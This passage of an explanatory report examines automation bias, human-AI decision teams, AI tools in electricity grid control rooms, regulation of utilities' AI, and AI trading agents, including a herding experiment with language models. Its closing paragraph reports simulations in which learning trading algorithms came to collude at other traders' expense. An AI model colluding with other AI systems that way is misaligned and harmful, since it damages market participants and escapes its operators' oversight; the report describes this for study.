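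Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and losing about 6 on the others. If every response counts equally and people's behaviour stays the same, the aid would be worth having unless it failed on more than about one event in five. In a control room, though, the events on which an aid fails may be the most important.

The participants were students with minutes of training, and the aid was a scripted program that failed far more often than a grid's protective relays do. But training and experience do not seem to remove the problem. Skitka reports that it persisted in a parallel study with pilots working in pairs. Later research found experienced pilots more likely than others to miss events that an aid had not reported. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid gave them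 a wrong suggestion.

### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor has to correct a failure as well as notice it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilots did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

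Endsley and Kaber divided control into four functions: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to a person, a computer or both. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening and what would happen next.

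While the automation worked, students handled the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They handled fewer when they shared the planning with the computer, possibly because sharing gave them too much to do. But the help that was most useful in normal conditions could do harm when the automation failed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which covers the same levels of automation, reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task without them.

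An experiment with a computer adviser for navigation had similar results. When the adviser failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer awareness of the situation, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Drivers in a simulator also responded to critical events much later when the car had been driving itself.

The delays matter most when there is little time to act, as in Spain in 2025. The results also suggest that a human on the loop who takes over after only watching will probably perform worse at first than someone who was already doing the work.

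### Human-AI teams

With a human in the loop, an AI system typically recommends something and a person decides. The largest comparison of such arrangements, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

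To compare experiments that used different scores, the researchers calculated an effect size for each:

effect size ≈ (team's average − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation

Teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss came mainly from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

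Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits Bainbridge's argument about supervisors who are less capable than the machine.

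Current AI systems are much stronger than those tested in these experiments, so there are probably more tasks on which the AI does better alone. If the old pattern holds, a human veto will lower average accuracy more often than it did in 2023. Newer evidence from the workplace is limited. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and still described over-reliance on AI as a critical challenge, but they focused on fields such as healthcare, law and public administration, where people do not face a grid operator's deadlines.

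Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for much of what grid operators do. Most of the experiments counted all errors equally, but a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves make this exception for settings where rare errors are extremely damaging.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A supervisor checks every one, catches 6 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the sound ones, or about 200. Leaving aside the supervisor's time, oversight pays if:

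6 × saving from a caught error > 200 × cost of a wrong rejection

The supervisor rejects 206 recommendations, and only 6 of those rejections (3%) are correct. For the rejections to do more good than harm, a caught error therefore has to prevent more than about 33 times the harm that a wrong rejection causes. Colleagues who see this record may start to ignore the supervisor, and the supervisor may stop objecting.

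The catch rate of 60% is close to the 59% of unannounced events that the students in Skitka's experiment noticed with the aid. It could be too high, because their aid failed on 12 events in 100 and this one fails once in 1,000, so the supervisor has much less reason to stay alert. The table shows how the threshold changes under other assumptions.

| Supervisor | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | A caught error must save at least |
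|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6 | 200 | 33 times the cost of a wrong rejection |
| Catches every error | 10 | 200 | 20 times |
| Catches only 35%, as students did with wrong instructions | 3.5 | 200 | 57 times |
| Rejects only 0.5% of sound recommendations | 6 | 50 | 8 times |
| Checks only the 200 riskiest recommendations, which include 5 errors | 3 | 4 | 1.3 times |

Better detection helps less than one might expect. Even a supervisor who caught every error would need a ratio of 20, because most of the loss comes from rejecting sound recommendations. Choosing which recommendations to check helps most, but requires a way to identify the risky ones in advance.

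For blackouts, the condition is easy to meet. If rejecting a sound switching plan costs $100,000 because operators have to use more expensive power plants, a caught error would have to save $3.3 million on average for oversight to pay. The 2003 blackout cost the United States at least an estimated $4 billion, so oversight would pay even if only one caught error in a thousand would have caused a blackout of that size.

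This assumes that rejecting the plan leaves the grid safe, but in an emergency, wrongly rejecting a plan can do as much harm as wrongly approving one. If a system had correctly recommended shedding load in Texas at 1:50 a.m. on 15 February 2021, an operator who rejected it could have caused the blackout.

Routine trades usually fail the test. If a bad trade loses $500 and rejecting a good one forgoes $100 of profit, the ratio is 5. The supervisor prevents $3,000 in losses but forgoes $20,000 in profit. Checking would also take about 333 hours at two minutes a trade, and many prices would have moved before the supervisor approved the trades. A few trades could still ruin the firm, as Citigroup's mistaken basket might have done if all of it had been sold, but a fixed size limit can catch those without anyone reading the rest.

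### What helps people notice errors

Giving people part of the work has the best support. Endsley and Kaber tested a level of automation called "action support", in which the person did the planning and shared the execution with the computer. People performed better this way than by hand, and they stayed involved. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a process by hand for a short period in each shift. But extra work can make performance worse. She cites a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions as well.

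People need a second source of information to catch a machine's mistakes, but having one isn't enough. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio could have found the truth by asking a neighbouring control room. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

Adding a second person may help less than companies hope. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the automated aid didn't announce, or 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31). The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, as a co-pilot has other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. But both students watched the same screen and heard from the same aid,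 so they had the same reasons to relax.

Warnings about automation bias have a modest effect. Some of the students in that experiment learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, against 3.84 with the usual training, but missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Telling students that they must check each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message, so companies should expect little from reminding staff to be careful after an accident.

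Practice with failures ought to work better than a warning, since people remember what they have used, but the experiments above did not test practice separately. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies. She also advised against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. As automation improves, operators get less practice in their daily work, so the company has to spend more on training.

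The case for fewer alarms rests more on accidents and arithmetic than on these experiments. If only 3% of alerts are genuine, as with the rejections in the worked example, ignoring one is usually the right decision. Removing false alerts makes the rest more believable, but doing so by raising the alert threshold can also hide real faults, and people may then take silence as proof of safety. Researchers are still studying how to balance false alerts against missed faults. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) studied how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affected people's trust in it and reliance on it when they had to keep simulated drones from colliding.

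Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice had no significant effect on team performance. This result is an average over very different experiments, so a well-designed display may still help in a particular job, but only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was.

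Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance so that people and AI each did the parts they were better at. On average, these teams outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results this could easily be chance.

### Does oversight shift the blame?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence. Many policies let an algorithm influence important decisions as long as a person oversees it. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the requirement gives false reassurance. It makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the people who built or bought it to the employee who failed to correct it.

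Bainbridge noted in 1983 that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A company therefore has a reason to employ a supervisor even if the supervisor achieves nothing. The causes of automation bias are also partly beyond the supervisor's control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users.

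Blame does not always fall on the employee. After the failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup, regulators fined the firms and faulted their controls. But both firms were subject to detailed rules on limits and monitoring, so regulators could say what management should have done. If the rules had only required a person to approve each order, the blame would have fallen on the trader.

The best reply to Green is that a weak check can still be better than none. In the worked example, the supervisor misses four errors out of ten but prevents six, which matters a great deal where an error could black out a region. This reply works if the company would use the system even without a supervisor. If regulators allow the system only because a person supervises it, removing the supervisor would also remove the system, so the four missed errors are a consequence of allowing it. The fair comparison is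 then between the supervised system and whatever people did before, including their own mistakes.

Green accepts part of this reply in his proposal, which would let agencies rely on human oversight if they first produced evidence that it works. For a grid or a trading firm, that would mean planting errors in realistic exercises and counting how many the staff catch. Ten planted errors would be too few, because a supervisor who catches 6 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, with 95% confidence. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50–70%. If the system makes one error in 1,000 recommendations, it would take 100,000 real recommendations to collect 100 errors, so most of the testing has to happen in a simulator. Staff who expect planted errors there will probably be more alert than they are on an ordinary night shift.

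## AI in grid control rooms

Electricity companies now use AI widely for forecasting, and at least one European control room uses it to recommend switching plans. There is much less evidence of AI controlling a transmission grid by itself. Operators have a chance to catch errors in a recommendation, though experiments on automation bias suggest they will miss some. They may not have that chance when a system controls the grid directly, because it can act before anyone reviews its decision.

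### Forecasts, recommendations and direct control

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade-press articles, reports that utilities use deep learning to forecast demand and weather and to manage trees near power lines. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone images for tree management. Overgrown trees disconnected three major lines in Ohio in 2003, so such routine uses may prevent as much trouble as an AI assistant in the control room.

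A forecast affects the grid only when an operator acts on it, but operators can't easily tell in advance which forecast is wrong. An operator who relies on one that is too low may have too few power stations running, and starting another can take an hour and a half, as it would have in Spain in 2025.

AI tools that recommend actions are less common. The Dutch-German transmission company TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions to suggest ways of preventing overloads. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which a language model helps staff check and coordinate requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance.

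Direct control by AI is best documented outside the control room. RAND studied two kinds of AI systems that have come into use in recent years: those that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and those that delay running household appliances until power is cheaper. RAND also says that grid companies have begun to use AI to isolate faults, but it does not name the companies or say whether a person approves the switching.

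| Use of AI | Status | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, weather and outages | In use | Staff |
| Analysing inspection images | In use | Staff |
| Recommending switching plans (GridOptions) | In use at TenneT | Operator |
| Checking maintenance requests | Pilot in California | Staff |
| Answering operators' questions (GridMind, eGridGPT) | Prototypes | Operator, if a company adopts them |
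| Adjusting demand in buildings | In early use | The software |
| Running a transmission grid without approval | No well-documented case | The software |

The last row is uncertain because US utilities have generally not had to publish what AI they use. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that his office knew the state's utilities had AI systems but that the extent of their use was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

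### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions deals with congestion, which occurs when more power would flow over a line than the line can safely carry. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) report in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that variable solar and wind output has made congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower. Two of the three researchers work at TenneT, so they are describing their own company's tool.

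When a forecast shows congestion up to 24 hours ahead, the tool searches for ways to reconfigure substations, changing how lines connect inside them so that power takes other routes. Operators see several options with evidence for and against each one. They choose a plan, coordinate it with colleagues and give the switching instructions, for example by telephone, which makes this a human-in-the-loop system.

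GridOptions generates its options using quality-diversity optimisation, which keeps the best plan of each of several kinds rather than looking for the single best plan, as an ordinary optimiser does. In a made-up example, a line is heading for 112% of its limit, and the search finds two plans for each number of substations.

| Substations reconfigured | Highest line loading in the plans found | Plan the tool keeps |
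|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101% and 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% and 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 93% and 90% | 90% |

An optimiser that only minimised loading would return the plan at 90%. An operator who sees all three plans may prefer the one at 91%, because changing a third substation adds work and another chance of error to lower loading by one percentage point.

Koster and colleagues expect this choice of options to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little, but their study did not test that. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

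The study set out to improve how operators and the tool work together. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators thought aloud about their decisions, which depended mainly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but weather forecasts disagree. When a line has just failed, the problem is clear but time is short. At present the tool gives the same one-way advice whatever the situation. The researchers designed a different way of working for each:

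- A day ahead, the operator picks two conflicting forecasts and asks the tool to test the plans made for one against the other. The operator may then wait before committing to a plan.
- Later, with a clearer forecast, the operator fixes the configuration of one substation and asks for the best second step. Repeating this produces a plan in stages, which the operator can carry out one at a time as conditions change.
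- After an unexpected outage, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan.

The study produced a prototype screen but did not measure whether it helped operators make better decisions. The design has some support from Kaber and Endsley's experiments, in which people stayed more involved when they did the planning themselves. But it could also overload operators, since the prototype needs a separate panel to keep track of the calculations they have requested.

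### Language-model assistants

A language model can write fluent advice about a grid without calculating anything correctly. Developers therefore use the model only to interpret questions, and established grid software does the calculations.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype of this kind from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A user might ask what it would cost to take a certain line out of service. The language model plans the steps and calls a solver, a conventional program that finds the cheapest combination of power station outputs within the grid's limits. Other software then checks the result, and the language model explains it. GridMind can also simulate the loss of each line in turn and rank the losses by the damage they would do.

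The researchers tested GridMind with six language models on standard test grids with 14 to 300 nodes. All six models succeeded every time on the 118-node grid. This is good evidence that they could choose the right tool and use it properly, but weaker evidence about their advice in a control room, because the solver gives the same answer whichever model calls it and engineers know the data for these test grids exactly. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* calls the results promising and quotes one of the developers as saying that the system doesn't replace operators.

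A different system with almost the same name, *Grid-Mind* (2026), assesses how a new connection would affect a grid. To guard against invented numbers, it gives the language model strict instructions, forces it to use the calculation tools, and checks the finished answer against the tools' results. It passed 49 of 56 test scenarios. The 12.5% failure rate doesn't apply to control rooms, where the tasks are different, but it shows that calling reliable software does not by itself make an assistant reliable.

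*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from work led by the US laboratory NREL, now called NLR, proposed an assistant specifically for control rooms. According to NLR's summary, also titled *eGridGPT*, the assistant reads operating procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, before recommending one.

Choi (2025), in *AVEVA PI System + AI*, still described eGridGPT as a proof of concept, in which the assistant exchanges information with other control-room programs. Such a demonstration shows that the parts can work together but gives no error rate. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents as an open question whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough to help operators. According to the same slides, operators most need assistance during abnormal operation, when they have to bring the grid back to normal. Developers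 have the fewest real examples of those conditions for training or testing an assistant.

### How the advice can go wrong

A learning system may perform badly in conditions missing from its training data. A model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had no example of the record demand of February 2021. New York's regulators call this weakness "functional brittleness". Search tools such as GridOptions don't need training examples to find a plan, but the forecasts they start from may come from a learning system.

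Wrong measurements can mislead any system, however good its calculations. In the earlier example of four lines supplying a city, losing line A raises the flow on line B from 300 megawatts to 500, which is above its limit. If an assistant's model still shows line A in service, the solver will correctly solve the outdated model and give 300 megawatts for line B. This answer would pass GridMind's check that calculated supply and demand match almost perfectly. MISO's analysis failed in a similar way in 2003, but its results stopped matching the readings, which gave staff a warning.

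Advice can also be plausible but unsafe. GridMind takes its numbers from solvers, but a language model decides which problems matter most. In one of its examples, losing a line would overload two others, to 118% and 121% of their ratings, and leave the voltage at one point too low. Losing a different line might cause a single, worse overload. Ranking the two losses takes judgement, and the model could rank them wrongly even if every figure were correct. A recommendation may also solve one problem while creating another. In Spain in 2025, the measures that damped the grid's oscillations also raised the voltage.

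Language models normally choose each word by probability, which adds some randomness to their answers. RTO Insider, a trade publication, quotes a speaker who called this a feature rather than a bug. Randomness may help in drafting a speech, but two operators who ask the same question shouldn't get different switching plans. Passing calculations to a solver makes the numbers repeatable, though the model may still send the solver a different problem each time.

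If an AI system's advice turns out badly, investigators need to know what the system did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. GridMind links every number to a stored result, so an engineer could repeat the calculation. Repeating it would not show why the language model chose that calculation, because the model's written explanation may not reflect how it made the choice.

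### RAND's simulations

An AI system that works well in one company could still cause trouble when many companies use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, tested this idea at RAND. Their working paper has not been through formal peer review. It adapts a published game in which power producers decide how much to generate and companies called load aggregators decide how much their customers use. The score for the whole grid is roughly:

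score = benefit of power used − cost of generation − penalty × mismatch between supply and demand

The best possible score is near zero and the penalty is large, so any mismatch has a large effect on the score. In each round, the program picks one player at random to choose again. Players usually take the option that benefits them most, but occasionally take a bad one.

The researchers gave some players AI, represented as a wider range of options, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications or a greater tendency to pick the best option. They tested each of these four versions separately, giving AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type, or to six players of one type only. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of about 1,400 runs of 1,000 rounds each.

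Only the wider range of options caused a decline. Players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only small changes to what they were already doing.

| Players who can consider every action | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| None | Settled at about −970,000 |
| One producer and one aggregator | Rose slowly to about −15,000 |
| Three of each | Rose faster to about −16,000 |
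| Six or more of each | Rose quickly, but more runs then fell towards a much lower level |
| All | Many runs fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there |

A little AI was much better than none, but too much was worse. The paper's text gives the best mix as six players of each type, but the graph it cites shows three.

A simple calculation shows why the number of AI users matters. Suppose a player who can consider every action makes a disastrous choice once in 1,000 turns, and the others never do. Over 1,000 rounds:

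chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − share of players with AI × 0.001)^1,000

The chance is 22% if a quarter of the players have AI, 39% if half do and 63% if all do. In RAND's model, the grid rarely recovered from such a fall, because the next player to move often could not make up for it.

The working paper doesn't model understanding, although RAND says in its article about the study that operators without AI struggled to understand the others' moves. The paper's players without AI steadied the grid because they could make only small mistakes.

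The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI gives players more actions to choose from without making bad choices rarer. When the researchers instead made AI players better at picking the best option, performance did not decline. They also could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and their version has no overloaded lines or cascades. It can't be used to predict how many companies could safely use AI on a real grid.

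Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight or limiting AI to less critical roles. Their simulations give more direct support for limiting the range of actions than for oversight, because no player in the game had a supervisor who could reject a choice.

RAND estimated AI's benefits using a separate model of one bitterly cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves and smoothed demand but had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These gains came from managing demand, so they don't show how much an AI assistant in a control room would help. The two models also measure different things, so the losses in the game can't be subtracted from these gains.

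### New York's inventory of utilities' AI

RAND's researchers wanted regulators to require power companies to report their use of AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. The utilities must also submit their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted standards for governing AI. They must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the commission will use these reports to decide what rules it needs.

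The regulators worried about invented information, bias, wrong settings and cyberattacks. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. National Grid said it would provide the inventory.

The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this definition could include automatic generation control, which has followed fixed formulas for decades. If utilities interpret the definition differently, their lists will be hard to compare. The first reports will also consist of companies' own accounts, and a list of systems doesn't show how often staff catch the systems' mistakes.

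The Connecticut petition deals more directly with human oversight. In it, the attorney general and the state's consumer counsel ask the utility regulator to obtain details of each AI system, including the level of oversight and the rules for its use. An Arizona inquiry starts from a more favourable view of AI. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened it in March 2026 to examine how AI could help deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026).

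### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, including AI that its maker intends as a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

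A program that detects dangerous equipment faults would probably qualify, while a forecast used only to buy power cheaply probably would not. GridOptions is harder to classify because preventing an overload protects a line but is also part of running the grid economically. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

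- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under another article, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each action a grid system takes, so a human on the loop can be enough.

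These duties would have addressed some of the failures in Ohio, where operators did not know that their alarms had stopped. But warning operators about automation bias is a weak safeguard, since such warnings had only a modest effect in Skitka's experiment. Halting an AI safely on a grid also takes more than switching it off, because if it has been controlling voltage, something else has to take over at once.

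An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as electricity supply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

### The argument for more autonomy

Supporters of more autonomy point out that people are already too slow for some of the work. Manual voltage control could not have stopped the final collapse in Spain. RAND describes AI as part of a grid that adjusts by the second, faster than operators can respond.

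The grid is also becoming harder to understand. A grid with 100 substations, each with nine alternative configurations, has 900 ways to reconfigure one substation, about 400,000 ways to reconfigure two and about 118 million ways to reconfigure three. At a hundredth of a second per calculation, checking every plan for three substations would take nearly two weeks. No operator could search these plans by hand, and a program needs an efficient search method to find good ones in time.

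Fast problems and complex problems need different kinds of automation. A fixed rule can connect a reactor when voltage rises, without AI. Finding a good switching plan may need AI, but if the congestion is hours away, an operator has time to approve the result. The case for letting AI act alone is strongest when a problem is both too complex for a fixed rule and too fast for a person. GridOptions does not handle such problems, and even the proposed search of up to five minutes after an outage would have been too slow in Spain.

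Supporters of wider AI use attach conditions. RAND wants companies to test AI in a controlled trial, or "sandbox", before connecting it to the grid, and to keep capable people overseeing it. Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the actions available to AI. CSIS, a Washington research institute, expects AI to reduce costs and improve reliability but says in *AI for the Grid* that it also brings new risks to manage. *Grid-Mind* constrains its language model with fixed rules. A control room could similarly let AI choose only among actions that conventional software has already found safe.

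A company could test the AI by recording its recommendations without acting on them and comparing them with what operators did. To be 95% confident that fewer than one recommendation in 10,000 contains a serious error, the company would need about 30,000 recommendations without a serious error. At 20 a day, that would take about four years. Most of those days would be ordinary, so the company would also need to simulate emergencies to learn how the AI behaves when the grid is close to collapse.

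## AI agents that trade

The programs behind the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's losses followed rules that people had written. An AI agent could instead read the news, choose a trade and place the orders without anyone approving each step. Few regulated firms appear to allow this in late 2026, but central banks are studying what would happen if many did. One worry is that agents could together destabilise a market even if each works as its owner intended.

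### What firms use AI for

Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. The best figures come from a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives the results by level of autonomy.

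| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some firms must use agents in more than one way. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, so 2% is about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

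A firm in the table may also use its agents to write code or answer customers and never to trade. The figure closest to trading is in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), where fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact steps such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned uses.

Other surveys have produced different results. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. The difference probably comes from what counts as autonomy, since an agent that sorts emails unsupervised is autonomous in a loose sense. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only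 about 21% had moved beyond a pilot.

These surveys cover companies, but individuals can also connect AI agents to personal brokerage accounts or to prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. A story about a bot that made its owner rich is weak evidence that such bots work or that many people run them. If 1,000 people each let a bot place ten random bets at even odds, about one of them will win all ten by chance and have the most impressive result to report. An individual usually has no risk desk, although in US share trading the broker's limits still apply to the bot's orders.

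### Similar models, similar trades

Firms that use the same AI model, or models trained on mostly the same data, may react to news in the same way. This would be correlated trading rather than herding, because the firms would not need to follow one another to make similar trades.

There is some evidence that the conditions exist for AI trading agents to behave alike. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers of AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships with such providers that firms reported in the Bank and FCA survey. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, reviews research suggesting that language models' answers vary less than people's and that the models tend to choose shares in large companies. None of this evidence measures how similarly real trading agents behave.

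To see why similarity matters, suppose 100 funds each hold $20 million of the same company's shares, and each has a 10% chance of selling its whole holding in a bad hour. Buyers will take up to $500 million of shares, or 25 funds' holdings, at close to the current price.

| Models in use | Average number of funds selling | Chance that sales exceed $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models that decide independently | 10 | About 0.0004% |
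| 4 models, each used by 25 funds | 10 | 5.2% |
| 1 model used by all | 10 | 10% |

If two of the four models try to sell, they will offer $1 billion of shares to buyers who want only half that much. The rest will sell only at prices low enough to attract new buyers, and those lower prices may lead the other models to sell as well. In the Flash Crash, falling prices and selling by programs reinforced each other in a similar way.

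In every row of the table, each fund sells in one bad hour out of ten, so a regulator who tested only one fund's model would see no difference between the rows. The regulator would have to compare the funds to see the danger.

Having a human supervisor at each fund might help less than expected. If a single model recommends that all 100 funds sell and half of the supervisors refuse, 50 funds still sell, twice as many as the buyers can absorb. But supervisors would take different amounts of time to decide, so the slowness that people usually object to in human oversight would spread out the selling. If the 50 sales arrived over several hours, new buyers might come in between them. Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, fears autonomous systems could move deposits and investments so fast that firms and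 regulators have less time to respond.

### The Federal Reserve experiment on herding

Hansen and Lee tested whether language models follow other traders. They repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 professionals from financial institutions in London traded an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

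The asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Eight participants trade one at a time, in random order, and each can buy, sell or do nothing. Everyone sees the price and the earlier trades. On their turn, each participant also receives a private signal, either white for 100 or blue for 0, which is correct 70% of the time.

Before the computer picks the next trader, every participant states what they would do if the signal is white and if it is blue. Someone who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while someone who would buy on either color after others have mostly bought is herding.

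In one version of the game, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. In another, herding can be profitable because the price rises too little after each purchase. The program that sets the price uses only a 15% probability that there is any news about the asset, while a trader with a signal knows that there is news. The following table applies the study's formulas to the first few trades.

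| Purchases so far | Price | Expected value after a good signal | Expected value after a bad signal | Best action after a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 30 | Sell |
| 1 | 54 | 84 | 49 | Sell |
| 2 | 58 | 92 | 69 | Buy |

After two purchases, the earlier trades alone imply odds of about 5.1 to 1 that the asset is worth 100. A bad signal changes these odds as follows:

new odds = 5.1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.2

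At odds of 2.2 to 1, the asset is worth about 69 on average, well above its price of 58, so a trader who wants to make money should buy despite the bad signal.

| Result | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Used the signal in both cases | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Took the same side whatever the signal | About 20% | 0–9% |
| Bought on bad news and sold on good news (first version) | 3.4% | 0% |

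When the language models did ignore their signals, they traded against the majority, the opposite of herding. But individual models differed greatly from the average. In the first version, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 used the signal in both cases most of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro more often acted on one signal and did nothing on the other.

The models relied too heavily on their own information and missed some of the profit available from following others. Hansen and Lee then told them when following the majority was the best choice, to approximate the tuning a financial firm would probably do. With this guidance, the models did herd when it was profitable, though they still tended to favor their own information. An agent tuned for profit could therefore behave less independently than the main results suggest.

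The models had also picked up human colour associations. The results were much the same as before when the researchers used green for good news and red for bad, but the models made very few rational decisions when the researchers reversed the colours.

The study provides little evidence about correlated trading, because each signal was drawn separately. The chance that eight separate signals all point the wrong way is about 1 in 15,000 (0.3 to the power of 8). If eight agents read the same news story, and it is as reliable as one of these signals, the chance that it misleads all eight is 30%. They could then all sell together while following their own information, which would not count as herding.

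Hansen and Lee also say they were not trying to model a realistic market. Their traders handled one unit at a time, had no borrowed money and faced no customers who wanted to withdraw. The language models were several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to the agents firms would use now.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Trading programs could also come to cooperate at other traders' expense. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have by competing. The algorithms used reinforcement learning: they tried different actions and repeated the ones that had brought the most profit.

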